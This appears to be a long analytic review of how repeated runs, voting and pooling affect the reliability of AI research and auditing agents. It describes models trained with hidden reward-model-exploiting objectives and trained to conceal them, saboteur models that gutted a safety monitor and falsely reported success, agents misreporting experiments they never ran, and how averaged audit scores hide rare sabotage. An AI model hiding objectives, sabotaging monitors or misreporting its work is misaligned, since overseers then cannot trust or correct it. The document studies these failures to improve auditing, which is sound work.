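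The published groups may explain some of the failure on Pythia-160M. Four of the seven contain a single head, for which the silhouette score is zero by convention, and the "previous-token" label of head 2.6 is doubtful. The published groups for the box circuit have similar problems. They include 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to find the right object and copy it. When Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples, head 14.13 attended most to the right object in only 2 percent of them. For head 24.5, the logit lens ranked a wrong object first in 66 percent. A low correlation can therefore mean that the silhouette score is wrong, that the experts are wrong, or both.

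The correlations are also less certain than their p-values suggest, because groupings made from the same descriptions are not independent. All but the correlation for Pythia-160M have p-values of 0.02 or less. The p-values are consistent with about 30 groupings per circuit, so the calculation probably pooled the agent's groupings with the baseline's. If so, some of the correlation may reflect a difference between the two systems, which would not help anyone choose between runs of the same agent.

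The box circuit shows another limit of choosing the best run. All the agent's groupings scored close to −0.13, and the best reached only −0.09, compared with 0.17 for the published grouping. The gap between the agent's average and the published score is 15 times the agent's spread, so more runs of the same kind would almost certainly not close it. The small variation suggests that the runs share a weakness, which selection cannot fix.

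The silhouette score also doesn't depend on the content of the descriptions. If two runs group the same name movers together but only one describes them correctly, both get the same score. The swap test could not have settled whether head 9.9 promotes only human names either, because it used only the task's own sentences. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and say that it does not solve all the problems they found. It is best suited to discarding runs with incoherent groups, and someone still has to check the descriptions in the remaining runs.

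### How much the best score flatters

The best of many scores is usually well above the average, even if no run is unusual. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of five 1.16, and the largest of 15 about 1.74.

On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the agent's scores had an average of 0.03 and a spread of 0.09, so its expected best score is 0.03 + 1.74 × 0.09 = 0.19. This is close to the 0.21 of the experts' published grouping, but the agent's actual best was 0.12. The one-shot baseline's best score matched the experts' 0.21, though its average was −0.08. On Pythia-160M, the agent's expected best score is 0.24. Its reported best was 0.15, which is still above the experts' 0.10.

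These best scores are accurate for the groupings that earned them, and someone who keeps a grouping that scores 0.21 on the 40 sentences has a coherent grouping. But the scores are misleading as a measure of what the system typically produces, and comparing the best of 15 attempts with a single published grouping favors the system. A fair comparison would use either the average score or a new set of runs that treats selection as part of the method and counts the compute it takes.

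Across the five circuits, the agent's best score averaged about 1.25 standard deviations above its mean, less than the 1.74 expected from 15 independent draws. This may be because the 15 groupings came from three sets of descriptions, each sorted five times, and groupings from the same set share any mistakes in its descriptions. If the descriptions fully determined the score, there would effectively be only three draws, and the expected advantage would be 0.85 standard deviations. The observed figure is between the two, but five circuits with rounded scores are too little data to estimate the effective number of draws. Fifteen separate investigations would take about five times as many tool calls, or about 32,000 for the six circuits.

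The acronym circuit does not fit this pattern. The one-shot baseline averaged 0.00 with a spread of 0.10, but its most coherent grouping scored 0.30, three standard deviations above the average. With only eight heads, moving one or two of them can change the score a lot. The agent's best score was also 0.30, so the two systems may have found the same grouping. Random groupings would rarely do this well, since the best of 15 would be expected to score about 0.05. Choosing the best run may therefore have recovered a good answer that most runs missed and that the average score does not show.

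### Runs that agree because the model remembers

Claude Opus 4.1 has memorized the Mary-and-John circuit in detail, so its runs could agree without good evidence. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit, it named every head in at least five of the six published groups. Its list of duplicate-token heads, which detect a repeated name, also included two that are not in the published group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

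This kind of memory is hard to notice in the results. Claude never said during its analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original research's terms. One exception was the one-shot description of head 9.9, which used the phrase "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published account perfectly, but that doesn't rule out memorization. Asking the model what it knows, before any experiments, is a quick check, though it can miss knowledge that the model uses but can't state.

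In their scrambling test, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with a shuffled copy of themselves:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

They shuffled the probabilities among the words for the logit lens, the weights for attention, and the changes in probability for patching. They ran both systems on the Mary-and-John task at seven noise levels, with three seeds each. Accuracy hardly fell up to $\alpha=0.7$, but above that it fell substantially for both systems.

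The drop at high noise shows that the systems did not simply recite the answer regardless of the experimental results. The stable accuracy at lower noise is harder to interpret. Haklay and colleagues accept that the systems may have remembered the answer or found a pattern that survived the noise. To see how a pattern could survive, suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 90 percent, and the shuffle moves this to an unrelated word. At $\alpha=0.6$, the unrelated word has a probability of about 54 percent and "Mary" still has 36 percent. Over several sentences, the top word would keep changing while the recipient's name stayed second, so a careful reader could still find the pattern.

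Despite the drop, memory may still influence ordinary runs. The agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so if the results contradict what it remembers, it may follow them and get a worse score. Clean results agree with what it remembers, but memory can still determine how it interprets an unclear measurement. Memory can also lead agents to the same published methods, which narrows the range of experiments they try.

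The best way to prevent an agent from answering from memory is to use targets whose explanations the model cannot have read. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called HyVE on 84 small transformers that others had trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. The programs give the correct role of each of the 163 components. The study left out the benchmark's two Mary-and-John models because agents might remember the answer.

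With four different language models, HyVE chose the correct role label, out of five, for 67 to 79 percent of the components. Its written descriptions scored only 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1, although the scoring was strict because two language models judged each description and the lower score counted. The labels are easier partly because 72 of the components are "mappers", so an agent that always answered "mapper" would be right 44 percent of the time. Its runs would also agree perfectly. Agreement on a coarse label is therefore weak evidence that the label is correct, even when there is nothing to memorize.

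### Re-executing saved experiments and rerunning the agent

Repeating an agent's work can mean running its saved code again, or giving a fresh agent the original question and letting it choose its own experiments. MechEvalAgent, an evaluator built on Claude Code, reruns the saved code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used it to check 30 interpretability projects. Human researchers had produced ten of them and agents the other 20, ten by replicating published work and ten by exploring open questions.

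For the replication check, a new session of the same model receives the plan and the code but not the final report, so it cannot copy the conclusions. It repeats the experiments and writes up what it finds. Another agent compares the two write-ups, and the numbers have to match within 5 percent.

In a project on acronyms, the original agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model, but the replicating agent got 0.72. The original code had an undocumented limit of the first 20 examples, while the replicating agent followed the written instructions and used all of them. The evaluator detected the difference in all three of its runs, but the human reviewer missed it.

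Rerunning the code cannot expose a false conclusion drawn from correct numbers. In a replication of the Mary-and-John work, an agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance. A rerun would presumably give about the same figure. MechEvalAgent caught the error with a separate check that compares conclusions with results, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it remembered. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, Tan (2025) describes agents that claimed to have removed components to test their role, although the code contained no such experiment.

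The evaluator varies between runs too, so Bai and colleagues ran it three times on each project. Under their main rule, a project passed a check only if all three runs passed it. They had noticed that Claude Code tended to avoid negative verdicts, and this rule makes a missed problem less likely. If each run independently overlooks a problem 10 percent of the time, all three overlook it only 0.1 percent of the time. But if each run also independently raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time, the rule produces a false alarm 27 percent of the time. With a majority vote, both error rates would be 2.8 percent.

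The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80 percent of the checks under the strict rule and on 89.4 percent under a majority vote. This favors the vote, but the human verdicts are an imperfect standard because only one expert reviewed each project and the experts missed 51 problems that the evaluator found.

Besides rerunning the old code, MechEvalAgent tests whether a finding holds for at least one new example or model. But it starts from the original finding instead of investigating the question afresh. Suppose the circuit-analysis agent had missed that head 9.9 ignores companies. Its code would still run, its numbers would match, and a new sentence about two people would confirm its description of the head. In a fresh run, the agent might try companies and find the mistake.

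## Larger repeated-run studies of other research agents, and majority voting

Researchers have rarely repeated an interpretability agent's runs more than a few times. Haklay and colleagues made three sets of descriptions per circuit, which is enough to show that results vary but not whether most targets vary or only a few. Larger studies have covered agents that repair software, improve machine-learning models, look for patterns in financial data or operate apps. These agents also work in loops, so their runs can diverge in the same way.

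Interpretability agents may not vary between runs by the same amount as the agents in these studies. Someone has to judge an explanation of an attention head, which can be partly right, whereas a program either passes its tests or fails. A coding agent can also notice mistakes by running tests as it works, but an agent investigating an unfamiliar model usually has no such check. The studies are more useful for showing how much variation comes from the tasks, the runs and the judges.

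### Coding agents on 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues conducted the largest study, recording 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests. They tested three language models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every problem ten times.

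The share of problems solved in one pass through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. In one scaffold, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8 and 25.2 percent of the problems at temperature zero. The average for another model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent at temperature zero, while its standard deviation stayed at 1.0 percentage points.

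These spreads look small because each score averages over 500 problems. Results on a single problem are much less predictable. In its better scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the problems on average. In five runs, it would solve 52.9 percent at least once, made up of 15.5 percent that it would solve every time and about 37 percent that it would solve only sometimes. It would never solve the other 47 percent. If every problem had the same 34.4 percent chance of success, five runs would solve 88 percent at least once and almost none every time. So the problems differ greatly in difficulty, and luck mainly affects the results on those of middling difficulty.

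The standard deviation of 1.5 points for this combination gives a rough estimate of how much outcomes depend on chance. If outcomes on different problems are independent within a pass, the average run-to-run variance per problem is 500 × 0.015² = 0.11. A yes-or-no outcome with an average of 0.344 has a total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23. Run-to-run variation therefore accounts for about half of the variance in single outcomes, although ten passes are too few to estimate this share precisely.

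Runs typically start to differ within the first 1 percent of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median first differing token was at position 5 at the normal temperature and position 56 at temperature zero. The agent has usually not called a tool by then, so both runs have the same evidence. Some of these first differences are harmless changes of wording, so their position does not show when the strategies diverge.

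### Many runs of a single task

Repeating one task many times is closer to investigating a single model. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) did this with agents that improve the training code of a program for predicting flight delays. They scored each result by its AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, on a million flights that the agents never saw. Six pairings of an agent with a language model, each run 52 times under fixed settings, account for 312 of their 584 runs.

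Among runs that followed the rules, the typical standard deviation of scores within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Retraining the same code changed the score by about 0.0002, so nearly all of the variation came from differences in the code the agents wrote. With three runs per pairing, a comparison of two pairings on the same model would put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

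If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$ and the true difference between two agents is $\delta$, the number of runs needed per agent is about

$$n=\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting the differences between agents on the flight task would take between 39 and 113 runs per agent. For SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine passes and a one-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

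Finding one good result takes far fewer runs. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, and the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the best attempt using flights that the agents could see. Scores on those flights ranked the runs in almost the same order as scores on the hidden flights. Interpretability agents rarely have such a reliable measure. For example, the silhouette score was almost useless for choosing between groupings on Pythia-160M.

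Even with a reliable score, someone has to check the runs before choosing one. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file, and the seven highest scores all came from these runs. Ten runs drawn at random from the 312 would include at least one of those seven about 20 percent of the time, and choosing the highest score would then select a run that broke the rules.

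Repeating the runs also could not reveal an error that all of them shared. The agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the hidden flights came from the same year. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

### Routine improvements and rare ideas

Some kinds of progress vary less between runs than others. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents try to improve published machine-learning models from 11 scientific fields, with 12 hours and eight GPUs per run. To measure run-to-run variance, they ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on six of their 20 benchmarks.

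On five of the six benchmarks, the runs gave similar results. On one that uses images from Mars, every run improved the score by 44 to 48 percent, mainly by switching to a stronger image model. On the sixth, PFDelta, which concerns the flow of electricity through power grids, the improvements were 64.4, 65.3, 32.5 and 29.4 percent, so the average of 47.9 percent is not close to any single run's result. Only two of the four runs found a non-obvious way to reformulate the training objective.

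One lucky run can also change a ranking. The main results used the run with 64.4 percent, which helped Opus reach an average improvement of 10.4 percent across all 20 benchmarks, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9.6 percent. With the worst of the four runs, Opus would have averaged 8.7 percent and fallen behind Sonnet.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that gains from routine engineering are stable and gains from insight vary more. The claim about insight rests on PFDelta alone, so it is plausible but not yet established. If it holds for interpretability, agents would report what the standard tools show directly, such as where a head attends, in most runs, but would think of an unusual test, such as replacing people with companies, in only a few.

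### Separating the judge from the agent

Automated tests and AUC add little noise to the scores, but a judge adds more. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise on 258 tasks in which an agent reads images and operates simulated apps. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged whether each run had succeeded.

The judge first scored the same recorded runs three times, and the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Rerunning the agents themselves three times gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70.

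A full rerun also includes a fresh judgment, so its variance includes the judge's noise. Subtracting the variances for GPT-5.4 gives 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56, or a standard deviation of about 0.75 points for the agent alone. For Kimi 2.6 the result is negative, which is impossible for a true variance and shows how imprecise estimates from three repetitions are, but the judge's noise was clearly not negligible.

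Repeated scoring reduces this noise but not a judge's consistent bias. On 100 runs that three experts also labelled, the judge rejected 12 of the 44 that most of the experts accepted, but accepted only two of the 56 that most rejected. Averaging several verdicts would probably leave most of this strictness in place. Another judge, a Qwen model, scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than a Gemini judge did, but scored other agents only 1.3 points higher.

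### How much agreement between runs is worth

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) provides a way to test whether a conclusion is more trustworthy when three runs reach it independently, because the correct answer was known in every case. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might predict them. It had to build a forecasting model and say whether the model would beat the historical average. In the null samples, none of the eight series had any predictive value, so a positive conclusion was a false alarm.

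Liu ran each agent three times on each of 20 null samples and 20 samples with a weak but real signal. The table also gives the agreement expected by chance. If an agent reaches a positive conclusion with probability $q$ regardless of the sample, three runs agree with probability $q^3+(1-q)^3$.

| Agent | False alarms | Three runs agree, null | Expected by chance, null | Three runs agree, signal | Variance due to repetition |
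|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 80% | 33% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 85% | 60% | 70% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 70% | 26% | 70% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 45% | 32% | 15% | – |

The false-alarm rates come from a larger set of 110 null samples, so the chance figures are approximate. The last column gives the share of variance in a single decision that comes from repeating the run on the same data, which is one minus the intraclass correlation. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest agreement on null data but not the lowest share, partly because an agent that rarely gives a positive answer will often agree with itself. With only 20 samples per condition, an agreement of 80 percent has a confidence interval of roughly 58 to 92 percent, so the differences between the three commercial agents are uncertain.

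High agreement did not make the conclusions reliable. A single positive conclusion from Claude Opus 5.5 is modest evidence of a signal, because it occurred in 74 percent of the samples with this signal strength and 34 percent of the null samples, a ratio of 2.2. If three runs provided independent evidence, three positive conclusions would raise the ratio to about 10.

The actual ratio is much lower. On null data, 20 percent of the samples gave split results, with one or two of the three runs positive. If the null samples had the usual false-alarm rate of 34 percent, all three runs were positive in 21 to 27 percent of them. The same calculation gives 64 to 69 percent for samples with a signal. Three positive runs are therefore only 2.3 to 3.3 times as common with a signal as without one, so the second and third runs add little.

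The runs make the same mistakes because they analyze the same data. In 41 of 80 null samples, at least one of the eight series looked significant by chance before correction for the number of series tested. Every run on such a sample has the same misleading pattern in its data. This can also happen with an interpretability agent if all its runs start from the same ten sentences.

Runs also share the same prompt. In a separate experiment, Liu added one sentence to the prompt about what earlier research had found. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a positive conclusion in 61 percent of samples when the sentence was encouraging, 46 percent with no added sentence and 32 percent when it was discouraging. Repeated runs with only one of these prompts would give consistent results without revealing the sentence's influence.

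### Majority voting

Majority voting accepts the answer that more than half of the runs give. The classic argument for it is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which assumes that there are two possible answers, that each voter is right with the same probability $p$, and that the voters' errors are independent. If $p$ is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as voters are added, but if $p$ is below one half, its accuracy approaches zero.

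With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

A majority vote among three independent runs raises an accuracy of 85 percent to about 94 percent, but lowers an accuracy of 30 percent to about 22 percent. With 15 runs, the 85 percent rises to more than 99.9 percent and the 30 percent falls to about 5 percent.

Separate runs on one target don't see each other's work, so their random choices are close to independent. But the assumption that $p$ is equal across targets fails because some targets are much harder than others, and voting may then not help even when average accuracy is above one half. Suppose an agent is right 90 percent of the time on half of its targets and 30 percent of the time on the rest, for an average of 60 percent. A majority vote over three runs raises accuracy on the easy targets to 97 percent and lowers it on the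 hard ones to 22 percent, so the average drops slightly to 59 percent. With 15 runs, the average drops to about 53 percent.

Liu did not test voting, but the published agreement rates limit how much it could have helped. A vote among three runs changes a conclusion only when the runs split, and then it overrules one of the three. For Claude Opus 5.5, the runs split on 20 percent of the null samples, so the vote would overrule an average run on about 7 percent of them. Even if every overruled conclusion were a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would only fall from 34 to 27 percent. For GPT-6.1 Terra, it would fall from 44 to 34 percent at best.

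Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When Liu told the agents to report a positive conclusion only if it was significant at the 5 percent level after accounting for everything they had tried, Claude Opus 5.5's false-alarm rate fell to 3 percent, but it also detected real signals in only 45 percent of samples, down from 74 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol's detection rate fell from 59 to 6 percent.

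### When the answers are open-ended

An interpretability agent usually writes a description instead of choosing between two answers. Voting then means plurality voting, which returns the most common answer even if fewer than half of the runs gave it. A judge first has to decide which descriptions count as the same, and any differences between those descriptions are lost in the vote.

Plurality voting can work well at low success rates if the wrong answers differ from one another. If each run has a 30 percent chance of finding the right description and no two wrong descriptions match, a vote over ten runs returns the right one about 86 percent of the time, because it usually appears at least twice.

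Majority voting fails when many runs make the same mistake. Suppose that head 9.9 really does ignore companies, and that an agent investigates it ten times. Each run has a 30 percent chance of testing companies and reporting that the head copies only human recipients. It has a 50 percent chance of using only sentences about people and reporting that the head copies any recipient. Otherwise, it reports something that no other run does.

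Ten runs have 97 percent coverage, so the correct description will almost certainly be among the results. But the vote returns it only about 24 percent of the time, less often than a single run would. More runs make this worse, because the ratio of correct descriptions to the common wrong one gets closer to three to five.

The vote also doesn't account for why the runs disagree. In a typical set of ten runs, three would have tested companies and seen no response, while five would not have tested them at all. An aggregator that read the experiments as well as the conclusions could give those three runs more weight.

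## Anthropic's investigator agent: from 13% to 42% by pooling parallel runs

Anthropic has tested an aggregator that reads the runs' findings instead of counting their conclusions. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigator agent that searches a language model for a hidden objective. A single run found the objective 13 percent of the time, while a "super-agent" working from the findings of many runs found it 42 percent of the time. This is a large improvement, but the super-agent probably still failed in many cases where at least one run had found the objective. If it had ten independent runs to work from, at least one would have been right about 75 percent of the time.

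### The hidden objective

The target came from an earlier experiment with human auditors, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings of their answers. If the reward model scores some kind of bad answer highly, a chatbot can learn to give such answers. Marks and colleagues trained their target to exploit these errors in the reward model.

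They invented 52 reward-model errors, which they called biases. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalize answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The target first trained on synthetic documents that present the biases as fact, such as a food blogger's post about an Oxford study on chocolate. Further training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the biases. It also exploited the other five, and even new ones it read about in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

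At first, the target sometimes admitted this when asked to explain its behaviour, so Marks and colleagues made one of the biases a penalty for such admissions and trained the target on prompts designed to expose its objective.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the target. Three had access to the model and a sample of its training data, and all three succeeded by finding the few documents about the biases. The fourth could only query the model through an API, and failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on the training data. This fits how the three teams found the answer, but the fourth team's failure doesn't prove it, because that team also lacked access to the model's internals. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, though Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search of the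 documents by meaning could have replaced it.

### A single run

The investigator agent has similar tools. It can chat with the target, search the training data by meaning and examine the target's internal features. In one run, it used an interpretability tool and began to suspect that the target recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this with a further check.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the agent was told to identify the root cause as well as the specific behaviours, and that the success rates measure how often it found the root cause. A run could list bottled water, chocolate and several other oddities and still fail because it never explained them. Boyer (2025), in notes for a reading group on the work, traces the root cause to the synthetic documents in the pretraining data.

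A run's success seems to depend heavily on whether it finds those documents. They describe the biases openly, so an agent that finds them can read off most of the answer. DAIR.AI's summary of the work reports that the best runs found all 52 biases, while failed runs often fixated on an early hypothesis or ignored the pretraining data.

The tools also affect the success rate. Boyer notes that the agent seemed to need either the search tool or the interpretability tool, and did far worse when the interpretability tool used data from all stages of training. The 13 percent rate is for what Bricken and colleagues call realistic conditions, and VentureBeat gives a range of 10 to 13 percent.

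Fixation is a good reason to start new runs instead of making each run longer. If an agent settles on a wrong hypothesis in the first hour and designs all its later experiments around it, several more hours will not help much. A new run starts without that hypothesis and has its own 13 percent chance of success.

### Ten reports

Bricken and colleagues ran many investigations in parallel and combined the findings in an "outer agentic loop". According to Boyer's notes, there were ten reports, chosen at random, and each run took three to eight hours. Ten runs would take 30 to 80 hours of agent time, but could all finish within eight hours if run at once.

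The figure of ten comes only from Boyer's notes. The word "loop" could mean that the super-agent just worked from these reports or that it also ordered further investigations.

The table shows coverage for $k$ independent runs if a single run succeeds 13 percent of the time, which gives $1-0.87^k$, and if it succeeds 10 percent of the time, the lower end of VentureBeat's range.

| Runs | Coverage at 13% per run | Coverage at 10% per run |
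|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 10% |
| 2 | 24% | 19% |
| 4 | 43% | 34% |
| 10 | 75% | 65% |
| 20 | 94% | 88% |

A perfect aggregator, which always recognized a correct report, would need only four runs to reach the super-agent's 42 percent.

It is reasonable to assume the runs are independent, because they make their random choices separately and all have the same target, so difficulty doesn't vary between them. The agent's habits, such as tending to ignore the pretraining data, lower every run's chance of success, but the 13 percent already includes that effect.

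The gap between 75 and 42 percent therefore suggests that the super-agent often received a report with the right answer but did not adopt it. If it succeeded only when at least one report was right, it adopted the right answer in 42/75, or 56 percent, of those cases. If it also had a 13 percent chance of finding the root cause itself when all ten reports were wrong, the figure falls to 52 percent. If the single-run success rate were 10 percent rather than 13, and the super-agent never found the root cause itself, the figure would be 64 percent.

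### Why a correct report can lose

On average, 1.3 of every ten reports are correct. Exactly one is correct in 37 percent of sets of ten, and two or more are correct in 38 percent. An aggregator that accepted a finding only if at least two reports agreed on it would therefore succeed 38 percent of the time, close to the super-agent's actual rate. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that ordinary caution about findings that appear in only one report would be enough to explain the gap.

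The correct report may also look less convincing than the others. Its explanation is that the target is trying to please reward models, while the other nine reports may give more familiar explanations, and several may share the same wrong one. A strict majority vote would do far worse than the super-agent, because fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten runs would have six or more correct.

The super-agent could avoid this by checking the evidence. A correct report can cite specific training documents, which anyone with access to the data can read, so one report that does this should outweigh nine that don't.

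There are several ways in which this estimate of the loss could be wrong:

- Runs may share a condition that changes from one set to the next. Suppose a faulty search tool prevents every success in half of the sets, and the success rate is 26 percent in the others. The average is still 13 percent, but the coverage of ten runs is only 48 percent, so the super-agent would have lost very little. Choosing reports at random from a large collection, as Boyer describes, makes this less likely because it mixes runs made under different conditions.
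- Further rounds would have the opposite effect. If the super-agent ordered ten more investigations, coverage would be 94 percent, and its failure to recognize correct findings would be worse than it appears.
- The grading may differ. If a run could win by mentioning the root cause in passing, but the super-agent had to commit to it as the main conclusion, part of the gap would come from the stricter standard.

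Scoring the ten reports in each set, as well as the super-agent's answer, would show how often a correct report was available and how often the super-agent rejected it.

### False leads

Pooling also collects the runs' mistakes. Suppose each run has a 5 percent chance of reporting a serious problem that does not exist. The chance that ten runs produce at least one such report is

$$1-0.95^{10}=40\%.$$

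An aggregator can reduce false alarms by requiring several reports to agree, but it then misses more real problems. The table shows this tradeoff for ten runs, using the 13 percent success rate and the assumed 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| Reports required | Real problem accepted | False alarm accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% |
| 2 | 38% | 9% |
| 3 | 13% | 1% |

The last column counts any two false reports as agreeing, even if they describe different problems. If they had to describe the same problem, the figures for two and three reports would be lower, unless the runs tend to make the same mistake.

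The hidden-objective game cannot measure the false-alarm rate, because its only target has a hidden objective. An agent that reported that every model was trying to please reward models would win every time. Measuring the rate requires running the same agent on models without hidden objectives.

### The red-teaming and evaluation agents

Bricken and colleagues built two other agents and tested them on models instructed to show one of ten odd behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user. One was a red-teaming agent, which tries to provoke bad behaviour in a target model. It holds hundreds of short conversations in parallel instead of one long investigation. According to Boyer, the agent used each of 255 starting instructions twice, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning of the 510 conversations.

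This agent brought out seven of the ten behaviours. That figure is closer to a measure of coverage than to a success rate for a finished audit, because a person still had to read the transcripts and decide which mattered. The filter reduces the reading by almost 90 percent, but it can discard a behaviour that looks harmless in each conversation. Some successes may also have been too easy. Boyer notes that the agent sometimes used the target's own instructions to uncover the behaviour, which would not work on a model that had acquired the behaviour in training.

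The other, an evaluation agent, received a description of a behaviour and had to build a test for it. In 88 percent of runs, the test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Bricken and colleagues found that the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. VentureBeat reports five runs per model, which implies six failures in 50 runs. Boyer says the agent failed on three behaviours: self-promotion, writing code that only passes the tests, and deliberately doing poor research. If all six failures involved these three, the agent succeeded in 60 percent of its runs on them and in every run on the other seven.

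The red-teaming agent had trouble with the same behaviours, as did a version of the investigator agent that could only talk to the target. That version failed on the last two despite 50 runs on each behaviour. If it never succeeded on them, its success rate on either is probably below 6 percent. These look like blind spots shared by different kinds of agent. One possible reason is that poor research can look like an honest mistake in any single conversation, however many an agent holds.

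Giving the evaluation agent an example of the bad behaviour made its results worse. According to DAIR.AI's summary, this happened because the example narrowed the range of tests the agent considered. Something similar could happen to a super-agent that begins by reading ten reports, most of them wrong.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

A later audit at Anthropic shows where the evidence disappears. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to evade an audit. When told to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of them deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception and reported that the problem was fixed. Two benign versions served as a comparison.

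Petri, an automated red-teaming agent, tested all five models, using about 700 starting instructions to generate about 2,100 transcripts. It scored and summarized each transcript, then produced average scores and an overall report for each model. The scores and reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one whose training examples contained the most blatant sabotage. The other two had average scores similar to those of the benign models, and their reports did not identify them as saboteurs.

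The agent had nevertheless found the evidence. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, including some cases where a model stated its intention outright. According to Treutlein and colleagues, this evidence got lost among thousands of other transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour.

Averaging can easily hide rare misbehaviour. Suppose an auditor scores 2,000 transcripts of each of two models for misbehaviour from 1 to 10, and the scores have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. If 20 transcripts of one model contain blatant sabotage and score 10, they raise its average by only 0.07. That increase would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the standard error of the difference between the two models is 0.06. Sorting the transcripts by score would reveal the sabotage immediately.

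The human auditor, Sam Bowman, worked in a similar way. He read high-scoring transcripts and correctly identified all five models within the two hours allowed. He put the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for the saboteurs and below 50 percent for the benign models. Random guessing would get all five right only once in 32 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

It is much weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly accused 30 percent of benign models would still clear both of these about half the time. The benign models also raised suspicions. One of them gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and Bowman cleared it partly because he could not find a second clear example. Reading the worst transcripts finds rare evidence, but it also turns up the strangest behaviour of harmless models, so someone has to follow up each lead.

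The two benign comparison models made the task unusually hard for the automated part of the audit. They misbehaved more often than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Treutlein and colleagues say the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had behaved as well as that version. On the other hand, the saboteurs did little to hide their sabotage. A model whose only sabotage was doing slightly worse work than it could might leave no incriminating transcript.

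The audit makes it more plausible that the super-agent also lost correct findings, because in both cases a summary of many results succeeded less often than the individual results would have allowed. But Petri's transcripts record short tests, while the super-agent read reports of long investigations, so the audit doesn't show how much of the gap between 42 and 75 percent has the same cause.

### Can agents replace human auditors in experiments?

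Bricken and colleagues also propose using parallel runs of agents as "consistent, replicable proxies for human auditors", since agents can start from identical states as often as needed. A human auditor can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Human auditors also differ in skill, and Marks and colleagues had only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds. Researchers could measure whether a tool helps by comparing the agents' average success with and without it.

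Runs begin from the same starting point but don't reliably reach the same conclusion, and only about one in eight finds the root cause. The success rate is repeatable only over enough runs. Ten runs would contain no successes 25 percent of the time, which could make a working method look useless. Even with 100 runs, the standard error of a 13 percent success rate is 3.4 percentage points.

Comparing tools therefore takes many runs. By the formula for comparing two agents, detecting a tool that doubles the success rate from 13 to 26 percent takes about 150 runs with the tool and 150 without it. At three to eight hours each, that is 900 to 2,400 hours of agent time. This is possible for a large company but hardly possible with human auditors, so the claim of replicability holds up for measuring averages.

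The claim is weaker when applied to humans. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their agents fail in ways people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. A tool that keeps better notes might help an agent a lot but a human team very little.

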